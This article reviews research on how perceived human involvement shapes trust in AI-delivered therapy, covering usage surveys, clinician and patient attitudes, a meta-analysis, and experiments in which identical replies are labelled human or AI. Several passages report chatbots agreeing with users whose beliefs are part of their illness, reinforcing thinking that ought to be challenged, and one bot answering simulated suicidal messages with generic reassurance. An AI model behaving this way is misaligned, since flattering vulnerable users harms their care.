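# Perceived Human Involvement and Trust in AI-Delivered Therapy

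## What AI-delivered therapy is, and what "human involvement" can mean

AI-delivered therapy is psychological treatment or structured emotional support in which an AI system writes the messages, with or without a person checking them. An early example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a therapist. For decades, its successors worked mostly from scripts, so their authors knew in advance what the programs could send. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, compose a new reply each time. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, trace today's safety problem to this change, because no one can vet every possible reply beforehand. This problem has led to interest in keeping a person involved in the process, and in how patients view that person's presence or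 absence.

Not everyone accepts the word "therapy" for what AI delivers. Fortune (2025) quoted Mario Treto Jr., who runs the Illinois agency that licenses professionals, as saying that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, and that AI cannot yet truly replicate any of them.

About one in ten US adults uses a chatbot for emotional support, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. Among adults under 30, the share is one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The health policy organisation KFF (2026) got a higher figure, 16%, because it asked more broadly whether people had sought any mental health information or advice from AI in the past year. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns,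 as one might with a companion, the share was 9%.

### The main forms in 2026

Most of this use probably happens on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which were not built for mental health. Olisaeloka and colleagues point to two behaviors that matter more in this setting than in others. The models state false things with confidence, and they tend to agree with the user, which is a problem when the user's belief is part of the illness.

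Developers of purpose-built therapy chatbots try to constrain the model. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 such systems, most of which follow cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT is a structured treatment in which patients learn to notice and test the thoughts that contribute to a problem and to change what they do about it. Much of it is homework. Someone who dreads parties might write down what they expect to go wrong at one, go, and compare their prediction with what happened.

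In 12 of the 21 systems, the developers had trained the model further on selected material, often transcripts of therapy sessions, and in nine they relied on detailed standing instructions. A few also filtered the model's input and output. In the experimental LLM version of Woebot, a CBT chatbot, software screened each user message, searched the company's own library for an answer, and screened the model's text before the user saw it. The best-known research system is Dartmouth College's Therabot, whose team published what Fortune called the first known randomised trial of a generative chatbot for mental health treatment. According to Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health (2026), the public still cannot use it. Anyone can download apps that bill themselves as AI therapists, but US users cannot rely on a regulator's approval to choose among them. The law firm Steptoe counts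 more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration, none of them for mental health.

AI is also used in online CBT courses. Patients usually complete a module and send in their written exercises, and a therapist replies in writing. These replies are the expensive part because of the therapist time they take, which Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) put at about 20 minutes per patient per week in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. The trial's project page at Stockholm University gives 15. In their nine-week course, an LLM drafted the weekly replies for some patients. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) tested automated feedback in a depression course that patients took without a therapist.

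### A ladder of human involvement

People can take part in such care to very different degrees. From least to most:

1. No one takes part. The AI writes and nobody reads, as with a general chatbot or the course that So and colleagues tested. Most of the 21 systems in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues ran without any reported human monitoring. A crisis-line number on the screen does not change this, since the people who answer that line know nothing of the chat.
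2. A person is on call for emergencies. ClearHealthCosts (2026) describes Tee, a chatbot from the online therapy company Talkspace, in which a clinician can step in if the conversation "veers too negative". Until then the software runs alone.
3. People monitor flagged conversations. Moderators did this for the chatbots Clare and Emohaa. Clare's developers set its filter to flag too much on purpose and left the sorting to human reviewers.
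4. A person reviews every message before it goes out. In the Swedish trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, a licensed psychologist read each AI draft first. Therabot's trial came close: clinicians supervised all of its replies and intervened 13 times to correct things such as inappropriate medical advice. A correction, though, reaches the patient after the mistake.
5. A human coach works beside the AI and has contact of their own with the patient. Limbic Care, a chatbot that Britain's National Health Service has used within ordinary group CBT, fits here, since patients had both the group and the program.
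6. A human therapist uses AI as a tool. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, have this in mind when they propose that therapists edit AI drafts and send the result. In ExpandXR, therapists direct AI characters in augmented-reality exercises for facing feared situations, and can stop the scene at any point.

The order reflects how much of the care a person supplies, which is at best a rough guide to how much that person changes the AI's output. The Swedish psychologist changed none of the drafts, so the patients who got AI feedback read only what the model wrote.

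### Actual and perceived involvement

The ladder describes actual human involvement, whereas perceived human involvement is what the user believes people do. The user sees only text on a screen and has to infer the rest from what the provider discloses, so they can overestimate or underestimate how much people are involved.

| | The user believes a person is involved | The user believes no person is involved |
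|---|---|---|
| **A person is involved** | A patient in an online CBT course knows that a therapist writes the weekly feedback | A user of a chatbot like Clare or Emohaa takes the chat for private, while moderators read the flagged parts |
| **No person is involved** | A user of an unmonitored therapy app supposes that a clinician looks in | Someone asks ChatGPT for advice at night, knowing that it is a program |

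The two mistaken users are invented, but the arrangements they misunderstood are real. Experimenters can also create the mismatch deliberately. Hlynsson and colleagues did this by telling some participants the truth about who wrote their feedback and telling others the opposite.

Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, suggest two reasons why a client's belief about whether a person or a program wrote a reply could matter even when the words are identical. One is a "genuineness gap", in which a client who knows that a program wrote a warm reply may not take it as evidence of being worth liking. The other is a "credibility gap", in which a client may doubt that a machine can treat anyone, expect little, and put less into the treatment. The paper argues for both hypotheses but presents no patient data on them.

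### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's belief that the system will give sound help. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system and acting on what it produces. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on whether its help is actually sound and safe for the task.

KFF's poll shows how use, trust and reliance differ. Among people who had used AI for mental health advice, 62% trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable mental health information, against 16% of those who had not. Use may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to try it, and a single poll cannot establish which. More than half of the users relied on AI without later following up with a mental health professional, while 42% did follow up. Some people may rely on a chatbot they don't much trust because of the cost of seeing a provider, which about one in five of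 those who used AI for any health question gave as a major reason.

Neither figure is evidence of trustworthiness, which requires direct testing. HopeBot, a chatbot that screens for depression, failed such a test when it answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance and did not direct the sender to emergency care.

### What studies measure

Before treatment, researchers can ask about stated willingness (whether people say they would use or prefer a kind of care), credibility (how sensible the treatment seems), and expectancy (how much improvement the person expects). Hlynsson and colleagues had each participant fill in a six-item questionnaire on credibility and expectancy twice, once imagining feedback from a human therapist and once imagining it from an AI.

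Other outcomes arise during care. Empathy ratings are judgments of a message or conversation by either the recipient or an onlooker. The therapeutic alliance is the bond between patient and therapist together with their agreement on goals and tasks; the Swedish team measured it weekly with six questions. Disclosure is what people reveal, and how much. Engagement is how much they use the treatment and whether they stay in it, and adherence is how closely their use follows the plan. The last outcome is symptoms, which the Swedish team measured with a 17-item questionnaire on social fear, avoidance and physical discomfort, scored from 0 to 68.

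A good result on one of these doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. Young adults are the clearest example of a gap between attitudes and use. They turn to chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, but *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 49% of adults under 30 think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% think they do more to help.

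Empathetic replies can also fail to help patients, because CBT often asks them to do what they would rather avoid. Some of the clinicians in the study by Lamm and colleagues found the AI's replies polished but generic, at times too empathetic and not challenging enough. Such replies could please a patient without reducing the avoidance. Herbener and Damholdt rank alliance and expectancy among the strongest predictors of how patients fare, but few experiments have tested whether raising either one causes improvement.

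### Kinds of study, and the size of an effect

In a vignette study, participants read a short invented case or message and judge it. The method is cheap and lets researchers control every word, but participants usually have nothing at stake and see only one reply, whereas a patient might see weeks of them. Lamm and colleagues used a similar design. They showed 54 clinicians five fictitious patient messages, each with one reply by a human therapist and one by an LLM, without revealing which was which.

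A randomised trial assigns participants to treatments by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, and a later difference larger than luck would produce is evidence that the treatment had an effect. Hlynsson and colleagues randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups, one of which was a waiting list for the course. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can show whether the whole package helps, but not what a human or an AI contributed to it.

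Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used a design that falls between the two. Participants had a real five-minute text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, human or AI, about an emotional event in their own lives. The researchers recorded beliefs, choice and ratings of the experience separately, which few studies do.

Researchers report the result as an effect size, usually Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The clinicians in Lamm's study rated the LLM's replies 4.31 out of 5 for empathy and the humans' replies 4.08, a *d* of 0.42. The differences in overall quality (*d* = 0.06) and fidelity to the treatment protocol (*d* = 0.03) were close to zero.

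The same effect size can mean different things on different scales. That 0.42 is about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, as rated by professionals reading about an imaginary patient. In the Swedish trial, one standard deviation was about 11 points on the 68-point symptom scale, so an effect of 0.42 there would be a difference of four to five points in patients' own fear, avoidance and discomfort. The whole treatment beat the waiting list by 1.23 standard deviations, or very roughly 14 points.

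## What patients, the public and clinicians say they want

Surveys and interviews with patients, students, the general public and clinicians generally find that most people want a human therapist when asked in the abstract, and that they accept AI more readily alongside a therapist than in place of one. Most other findings differ between studies, because people's answers depend on what the AI would do and what they imagine having instead.

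### When a therapist borrows an AI's words

To test how a therapist's use of AI affects people's view of therapy, Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell asked 201 adults, with an average age of 43, to rate psychotherapy under five arrangements on a scale from 1 to 7. In one arrangement of the vignette study, published in August 2026, the therapist used no AI. In the other four, an AI helped with the therapist's side of the dialogue, either in live telehealth (a remote appointment) or by text, and the therapist either told the patient about the AI or did not. Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* gives the average rating without AI and how much lower the rating was for each of the other four. The right-hand column shows the ratings calculated from those figures.

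| Arrangement | Fall in acceptability | Acceptability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 6.57 |
| AI help in text, disclosed | 2.89 | 3.68 |
| AI help in telehealth, disclosed | 3.09 | 3.48 |
| AI help in telehealth, hidden | 4.65 | 1.92 |
| AI help in text, hidden | 4.80 | 1.77 |

Therapy with openly disclosed AI help scored below the scale's midpoint of 4, on the unacceptable side. Hiding the AI lowered the score by another 1.6 points in telehealth and 1.9 in text, to near the bottom of the scale. Willingness to continue therapy followed a similar pattern. Whether the session was by text or telehealth made little difference.

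Respondents rated therapy from a therapist who uses AI as a tool about three points below therapy without AI, even though this arrangement has the highest level of human involvement on the ladder. That doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply want as much human involvement as they can get. Respondents seem to have minded AI helping with the therapist's words. The "genuineness gap" that Herbener and Damholdt describe would predict this, since software may have suggested the therapist's warmest sentences.

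Respondents can rate hidden AI only after researchers have told them about it, so its acceptability scores reflect how people feel about finding out. A patient who never found out would not have that reaction. Whether a therapist may ever rely on a patient not finding out is an ethical question that acceptability scores can't settle.

Shaw and Bell also sampled the general public, and people looking for a therapist might answer differently. Age, background and experience of therapy made little difference within their sample, though respondents who already knew therapeutic chatbots judged disclosed AI slightly more favorably. The vignettes covered only AI that improves the therapist's communication, not the software many clinicians use to transcribe or write up notes.

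### What patients want a person for

Lee, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, asked about the reverse case, in which an AI delivers the therapy, with or without human involvement. They interviewed 29 patients of a Massachusetts health system who reported an anxiety diagnosis. Most wanted some human involvement, and participants worried that people would see the AI as a replacement for therapy. Still, 21 of the 29 were positive, if hesitant, largely because an AI could reach people who can't get care. About half voiced negative opinions, so some held both views. A smaller group wanted AI limited to administrative work.

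Their reasons show that they wanted different things from "human involvement". Several doubted that a program could offer empathy. A 35-year-old man wanted the system to bring in crisis staff at once if a user spoke of suicide. A 27-year-old woman expected people to ask where the details of their lives would go and "who is monitoring this". The man would be content with a person on call, whereas the woman saw human monitoring as part of the risk. People with depression in Hong Kong who helped design an add-on chatbot for psychiatric patients faced the same tension and valued a balance between privacy and safety monitoring, according to *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*.

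Lee and colleagues held their interviews between December 2022 and February 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release, when most participants knew chatbots from online shops and customer service. One woman complained of having to "go through 400 chatbots" to get an answer from her bank. Opinions based on those experiences may not apply to current models. The sample was also narrow. Of 784 patients who appeared eligible, 29 completed the study, and the researchers had excluded anyone with a history of suicide attempts or psychosis, the people for whom having a person on call would matter most. Some of the co-authors work for the company Ieso Digital Health.

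How people react to combining AI with a human therapist seems to depend a good deal on which one they start with. Lee's patients welcomed the addition of a human to AI therapy, while Shaw and Bell's respondents thought adding AI to a human therapist's care made it worse, though the two arrangements are not very different. *Why People Are Using AI for Mental Health*, by the online therapy company BetterHelp, reports something like both reactions from a nationally representative survey of 2,000 US adults. In that survey, 74% would never trust AI more than a licensed professional, yet 46% thought AI most effective when paired with a human therapist. BetterHelp sells human therapy, so both results suit its commercial interests.

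Future clinicians interviewed in Germany similarly rejected AI as a stand-alone therapy but accepted it as a supplement. *Students' Perspectives on Digital Psychotherapy* (Robitzsch, Lalgi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten psychology students and ten medical students, conducted in spring 2024. Nine of the 20 had been therapy patients themselves.

Most of the interview was about an imagined clinic that would offer a full day programme through a screen, with staff from all the usual professions. Here too, all 20 students wanted some meetings in person. Fifteen said that patient and therapist should build their relationship face to face before going digital. The students worried about remote therapy even with human staff, so some apparent resistance to AI may be resistance to therapy on a screen.

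Questionnaires with larger samples show less enthusiasm. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 German-speaking adults online in 2023, with a raffle as the incentive. Participants rated their agreement with ten statements, written for the study, on a five-point scale. One was about therapy exclusively with an AI, another about AI sessions that psychologists review regularly (for example, once a month), and a third about an AI session to bridge the wait for a therapist.

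Answers were roughly neutral overall. Apps and diagnostic uses were the most popular, and robots the least. Men were more positive than women about AI in psychotherapy, which was the only statistically significant group difference on that topic. Education, symptoms and past therapy made no clear difference.

Nagel and colleagues had expected people to favour AI under human guidance over AI on its own. Their questionnaire tests this only crudely, because the final scale combines answers about quite different arrangements into one score. The statistics supported combining them. People who liked one use of AI tended to like the others, and after the researchers dropped two of the ten statements, the remaining eight fitted a single dimension. Many respondents may have had no settled view about monthly reviews or waiting lists and simply reported how they felt about AI in general. Scores rose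 with general acceptance of AI (a correlation of 0.45) and fell with general fear of it (−0.38). These correlations are moderate, so views about therapy in particular may also have affected the scores.

### Why pooling the studies does not settle it

Fan, Xie and Xia (2026), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*, combined ten studies with 1,967 participants that compared acceptance of AI with acceptance of a conventional treatment. The average difference was slightly against AI, with a Hedges' *g* (Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples) of −0.171. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.908 to 0.566, so the data are reasonably compatible with a true average anywhere from a strong preference for conventional treatment to a moderate preference for AI.

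More studies of the same kind might not narrow the range much, because the results really do differ from one another. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 98%. The average of −0.171 probably describes hardly any of the groups studied. Fan and colleagues recalculated the average with each study left out in turn and got values between −0.312 and 0.035, so no single study is responsible for the variation.

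Part of the variation came from what the AI was compared with. Participants accepted AI more than bibliotherapy (working through written self-help material). Acceptance did not differ significantly between AI and human therapists, but the data varied too much to show that people regard the two as equal. The results also varied with the type of AI and with culture, but the cultural comparison is based on little evidence. The Southern European group, for instance, was a single study of people in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

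That study is almost certainly *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots* (Arbanas, Periša and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023, 89 patients on medication for a mental disorder asked psychiatrists, pharmacists, ChatGPT and a Croatian chatbot about their illness and their drugs, then rated the answers. Psychiatrists scored highest, with 4.67 out of 5 on the illness and 4.51 on the drugs. Real patients judging real answers is better evidence than a vignette study, but they were rating information, which is only a small part of therapy.

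Fan and colleagues counted willingness to use AI, general attitude, trust and satisfaction all as "acceptance", so the pool mixes different kinds of judgment. People can say they are willing to use AI before trying it, but satisfaction usually comes afterwards.

Later and larger studies reported lower acceptance of AI. With only ten studies, this could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the public may have become less accepting of AI therapy as it became a practical possibility, or small early studies that found high acceptance may have been more likely to be published. A lopsided plot of the results hints at the second explanation, although the formal test for asymmetry fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.055).

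Unlike most recent results, one older study found that 55% of participants preferred AI therapy overall, according to Psychotherapy Notes, a blog for therapists, even though just over half trusted a human more with their data. They liked being able to reach it at any time and from anywhere. Fan and colleagues rated the certainty of their own evidence as very low, the bottom grade on the standard scale for medical evidence, and that rating seems right.

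### What clinicians accept AI for

Clinicians who use AI mostly use it for paperwork. In *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), the American Psychiatric Association's survey of its members, 20% used AI for clinical notes and 12% for administrative tasks, while 40% had not used it in their practice. Members were split on AI-assisted treatment, with 40% considering it riskier than traditional approaches, 38% expecting AI to make professionals more effective, and 23% unsure. The *It's Complicated AI Report 2025* (2025), a survey by the Berlin therapy platform It's Complicated, found that 51.2% of the private-practice therapists who responded had experimented with AI, again mainly for tasks outside treatment.

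For *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots*, Goldie, Dennis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 Australian practitioners in mid-2024. Each picked the three most useful chatbot functions from a list of 11, which ranged from writing case notes to counselling. Fifteen chose case notes. Of the three functions the researchers had predicted would lead, it was the only one chosen clearly more often than expected by chance. One practitioner called writing case notes time-consuming and aversive, and looked forward to spending the hours on clients instead.

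They wanted to check the output even for background tasks. Several had found ChatGPT unreliable on references, and one wanted the clinician to "have the final say" on any literature it suggested.

The practitioners worried more about AI that would talk to clients. One compared recommending a chatbot to recommending an unapproved treatment, for which the clinician might be liable. That worry would remain even if the chatbot worked perfectly, because it is about who is responsible for the outcome. The same practitioner could see a chatbot as an emergency point of contact but would not feel comfortable recommending it in cases of complex risk. Another doubted that AI could help people whose difficulties come from early attachment wounds.

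Goldie and colleagues then showed the practitioners an 11-minute recording of a chatbot they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the recording, a fictional client used the chatbot for an assessment, counselling and a gratitude exercise, and the client's fictional therapist used it to write notes and plan sessions. On a four-point scale, the practitioners' average likelihood of recommending a chatbot to a client rose from 2.09, just below the middle of the scale, to 2.64, just above it (*d* = 0.68). After the recording, 12 of the 22 who gave a rating were likely to recommend one.

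Before the demonstration, only one of the 23 practitioners reported having used such a chatbot for mental health support, so some of the initial reluctance was due to unfamiliarity. But the study had no comparison group, and practitioners who have just watched a research team's demonstration may feel some pressure to be encouraging. A recording made to illustrate a tool's uses is also unlikely to show much of its failures.

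Concern about AI within the profession has grown even as its use has increased. In an American Psychological Association survey covered in heise online's *AI in psychotherapy*, 60% of respondents worried about inaccurate output, up from 44% a year earlier, and 64% about unpredictable harm to society, up from 54%. Among therapists surveyed by It's Complicated, accuracy was the most common concern, at about 71%, followed by losing the connection with the client.

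The American Counseling Association ran a survey with the television station NBC New York that reached more than 770 counsellors and more than 2,000 psychiatrists. According to the association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026), the counsellors agreed that AI can sometimes help as a supplement to therapy but cannot replace a human therapist.

Most of these numbers come from bodies that represent clinicians or sell their services. The respondents have a stake in the answer, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. In *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (2026), the psychotherapist Aaron Balick, who has talked to many therapists about AI, attributes their nervousness both to concern about harm to clients and to self-interest, since a profession that felt safe from automation may not be. Yet when Lamm and colleagues hid which replies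 an AI had written, clinicians rated the AI's replies about as good overall as the human therapists'. Clinicians may object more firmly to AI as a category than to what it writes, but the study used single replies to invented patients, so it could not test the worries about risk and responsibility.

### How clients' own AI use reaches the therapy room

Clinicians may have less control over patients' use of AI than surveys of clinicians' preferences imply, because patients already use it between sessions. Sentio, a nonprofit that trains therapists in California, cites the American Psychological Association's 2026 survey on chatbots, in which 77% of psychologists said their patients were using AI. More than a third said patients were using it as an additional mental health provider.

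JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that 33.3% of mental health professionals had met a patient using AI for mental health. In the 2026 edition of the It's Complicated survey, *The Third in the Room*, 72% of therapists had heard at least one client talk in a session about using AI for mental health, up from 65% the year before. The surveys asked different questions of different groups (psychologists, members of a digital psychiatry society and therapists on a booking platform), whose clients also differ. "Using AI" is a much broader criterion than using it for mental health and saying so in a session.

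Balick's article on *The Third in the Room* gives conflicting figures for how many clients who use AI have told their therapist. Balick writes in the headline that six in ten have not, but in the body that "only six in ten" have, so the share who have not is either about 60% or about 40%. In the same sentence of the body, Balick writes that most such clients are "flying under the radar", which fits the higher figure. Either way, a therapist can't assume that a client who uses AI will mention it.

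It's Complicated (2026) ran the survey itself, and the company makes its money by connecting clients with human therapists. Anyone in Europe could answer anonymously in about five minutes. The 324 clients and therapy seekers and 300 therapists who answered were volunteers, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to take part. The rise from 65% to 72% could reflect a change in who answered.

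Social disapproval may be one reason people keep quiet about using AI. In Verasight's *A third of Americans view AI-as-therapist users negatively* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults, 35% had a negative view of people who use AI as a therapist or mentor, 10% had a positive view, and 55% had no view either way. People who expect their therapist to share the negative view, or to feel slighted, have a motive to say nothing. Disapproval could also lead people to tell researchers they like AI less than they do.

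Some clinicians would rather ask clients directly how they use AI. Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026) presents the case that if clients bring their chatbot conversations into the session, the therapist can learn what is causing them stress, or that they are using the chatbot to avoid confronting someone. One expert it quotes expects the chatbot conversations to be a "treasure trove of information".

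Therapists also have reason to ask about chatbot use because it may be affecting the client. *The Third in the Room* found that 69% of clients worried that AI reinforces their thinking when it ought to challenge it, and that 96% of respondents used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. A client in Portugal found comfort in unloading thoughts on a bot but then found it "easy to get stuck in a rumination loop". Scientific American reported that more than a third of psychologists whose patients use AI for therapy or companionship described some dependency among those patients. The psychologists could judge only the patients whose use they knew about, and a patient in trouble is more likely to bring it up.

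The client in these cases has a human therapist, but the therapist never sees the AI's advice unless the client mentions it. The client could easily feel that a professional is looking after all of their care when the professional knows about only part of it.

### An ideal therapist or nobody

Most of the questions so far lead people to imagine a competent therapist who is available to see them. For example, according to It's Complicated's own summary of its 2026 report, 85% of clients would still choose a human therapist over AI, but the question assumes they could see one. The credibility questionnaire in the Swedish trial also treated a human therapist and an AI as equally available.

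Many people have no such choice. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, 41% of US adults with an anxiety, mood or substance use disorder had received treatment in the previous year, according to a figure cited by Lee and colleagues. Patients in Germany wait from weeks to several months for outpatient therapy, according to Robitzsch and colleagues. In Britain, NCPS (2026), a professional body for counsellors, found that 70.9% of its members had supported clients who went private because of delays in the National Health Service. For people who can't afford private care, the realistic alternative to an AI is a long wait without a therapist, so a preference for a human therapist is a poor guide to whether they would use an AI.

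Several results suggest that attitudes shift when the alternative gets worse. The meta-analysis found AI ahead of self-help reading but not ahead of therapists. The German students accepted remote therapy as a fallback when patients could not attend in person. *A bridge, not a destination* (Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga, 2026) analysed 7,949 comments under ten YouTube videos about AI and mental health. Commenters welcomed AI as a bridge where human care was missing and resisted it as a replacement. These opinions are useful because they were unprompted, but people who comment on videos are an unusual sample, and the video with the most comments was a 2022 essay about therapy apps that came out before ChatGPT.

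The way people use AI is consistent with this. Uninsured adults in the US were about twice as likely as insured adults to report using AI tools for mental health advice, according to KFF Health News. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had. Neither comparison isolates the effect of lacking a therapist, because uninsured people also differ from insured people in age and income, and people in distress have more reason to look for help of any kind.

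A better test would keep the AI service the same and randomly assign people to different alternatives. One group would choose between the AI and a therapist next week, another between the AI and a therapist in six months, and a third between the AI and nothing. If the share choosing AI rose steeply from the first group to the third, the usual surveys would be measuring how much people like therapists and would be weak evidence of whether they would refuse AI. None of the studies above did this. Shaw and Bell, for instance, compared AI-assisted therapy with ordinary therapy, but did not test a case where the alternative was no therapy.

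Some people who choose AI may prefer it rather than see it as second best. In *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, a 2026 survey of Australian adults, participants named the service they would ideally use in future. Of 82 people, 43 chose both AI and professionals, 22 chose professionals only and 16 chose AI only. About a fifth therefore wanted no professional, though they may have taken price into account when choosing their ideal. Those who explained their answers often mentioned that AI is free and immediately available, and they described cost and access as drawbacks only of professionals. They disagreed more about the quality of the support.

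People can want both a therapist and a chatbot without wanting the two blended. Someone who sees a therapist on Tuesday and types to a chatbot on Thursday night always knows who is answering, but Shaw and Bell's respondents had to imagine the two mixed in a single sentence. That may be why a majority of the Australians wanted AI alongside professionals while the vignettes scored so poorly.

People who have used both chatbots and human therapists do not always rank them as the public would. Balick recounts a 2025 Sentio survey of US adults with mental health difficulties who use AI. Among those who had also seen a human therapist, more than a third found the chatbot more helpful, and about one in four found it less helpful. Sentio's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* reports that 48.7% of the whole sample used large language models for therapeutic support. Because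 Sentio surveyed only AI users, it left out people who had tried a chatbot once and given up and people who would never try one, so the comparison probably favors the chatbots.

Ease of talking may matter to such users as much as price. The pollster Ipsos BVA surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland for the French data protection authority and the health insurer Groupe VYV. Nearly half had discussed personal or intimate matters with a chatbot, and more of them found it easy to talk about mental health with a chatbot than with a psychologist. The clients in *The Third in the Room* were older and mostly attached to human therapy, but 47% of those who used AI still found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist, while 13% found it harder.

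## How the label "human" or "AI" changes the way the same words are received

Label experiments ask people to judge real messages, whereas people who tell a survey that they prefer a human therapist are often comparing two things they have only imagined. Researchers keep the message, or at least the way of producing it, the same and vary only the source label, which is what they tell each participant about who wrote it. The best designs assign the labels at random, so if one group rates the message higher by more than chance would explain, the belief about the source caused the difference.

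The method usually involves deceiving some participants. When an AI has written every message, the researchers have misled the people who got the human label. Some of these people may not believe the label, and their ratings will make its effect look smaller than it is.

### One reply, two labels

Rubin, Li and colleagues used this method in nine studies with 6,282 people (*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, 2025). In the first, 725 participants wrote about a recent emotional experience. The researchers told some that an AI was composing a reply, and others that another participant was. After 60 seconds, everyone got a reply from the language model GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted to answer that person's story with understanding, shared feeling and care.

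Participants who believed that a person had written the reply found it more empathic. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, reports a modest difference of *d* = 0.34. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one with the human label would have given the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The gap was a little larger (*d* = 0.43) for positivity resonance, which averages how far people felt mutual warmth, uplift and trust.

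Zhao repeated the experiment for a class at Stanford, with a newer model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) and an older set of participants, 272 after exclusions. Replies labeled as human again scored higher, by 0.47 on empathy and 0.37 on positivity resonance. On the 100-point resonance scale, the averages were 77.6 with the human label and 69.7 with the AI label, so people still liked replies they thought came from a machine.

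Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern with longer and shorter replies, different delays and other language models. According to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, participants also reported more comfort, validation and happiness, and less distress and annoyance, when they believed a human had written the replies.

### What the AI label takes away

Psychologists often divide empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels, affective empathy is feeling it with them, and motivational empathy is caring about their welfare and wanting to help. In one of their later studies, Rubin and colleagues prompted the model to stress one part at a time. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that participants rated replies that mainly showed understanding almost the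 same under either label. Participants rated replies that stressed shared feeling or care more highly when they thought a person had written them.

Zhao found something similar. The gap was clear for affective and motivational empathy, but smaller and not statistically significant for cognitive empathy (*p* = 0.078). So people seem more willing to believe that a program understands why they are upset than that it is upset for them.

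Rubin and colleagues asked participants who thought they had a human partner how much they suspected that an AI had helped. Nobody had suggested this to them, but the more they suspected it, the less empathy and support they felt in the reply. This is weaker evidence than the main result because suspicion was not randomly assigned, and a reply that seemed flat may have led people to suspect AI help. In Zhao's smaller sample, the relationship ran in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Zhao wonders whether people now mind AI help less, as long as a person is still behind the message.

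If suspicion of AI authorship lowers ratings, it could hurt therapists who write every word themselves. A patient in an online course can't see who drafted the weekly feedback, and many people now associate polished, warm paragraphs with chatbots.

Rubin and colleagues also offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one, and many chose to wait. Steigman (2025), in *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, reports that people would wait days or even weeks. Those who waited expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely, while those who took the AI reply mostly wanted speed or were curious. Some participants would wait just for a person to read their story, without a reply. Waiting is easy in an online study, though, and someone in distress at two in the morning might choose differently.

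### Therapists under the two labels

While the replies in these studies came from supposed strangers, *Perceptions of Therapists Identified as AI Generated or Human*, by Blake, Berman and Solomon, tested the label with a therapist's voice. Its 300 participants each listened to two recordings with identical content, both by a human therapist. The researchers introduced one therapist as AI-generated and the other as human. Listeners rated the therapist labeled human higher on empathy, the credibility of the treatment and how well they expected it to work.

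Every listener heard both versions, so they could easily guess what the researchers were studying. That could make the gap larger than if each person had heard only one label. Still, credibility and expectancy fell, as Herbener and Damholdt's "credibility gap" would predict, and in this study the label alone caused the fall.

*Revealing the source* (Jain, Pareek and Carlbring, 2024) collected ten everyday problems from young adults, such as feeling unproductive and failing to carry out plans. Each problem had one reply from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and one from a master's student in clinical psychology. At first, 140 people rated the replies believing that human counsellors had written them all. They rated ChatGPT's higher for authenticity, professionalism and practicality.

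Six months later, 111 of them rated the same replies again, this time knowing the sources. Ratings of the students' replies rose on all three qualities (*d* between 0.42 and 0.57), while ChatGPT's hardly changed. The students' replies now scored higher on authenticity, averaging 37.66 out of 50 against ChatGPT's 34.85, and the two were about level on professionalism and practicality.

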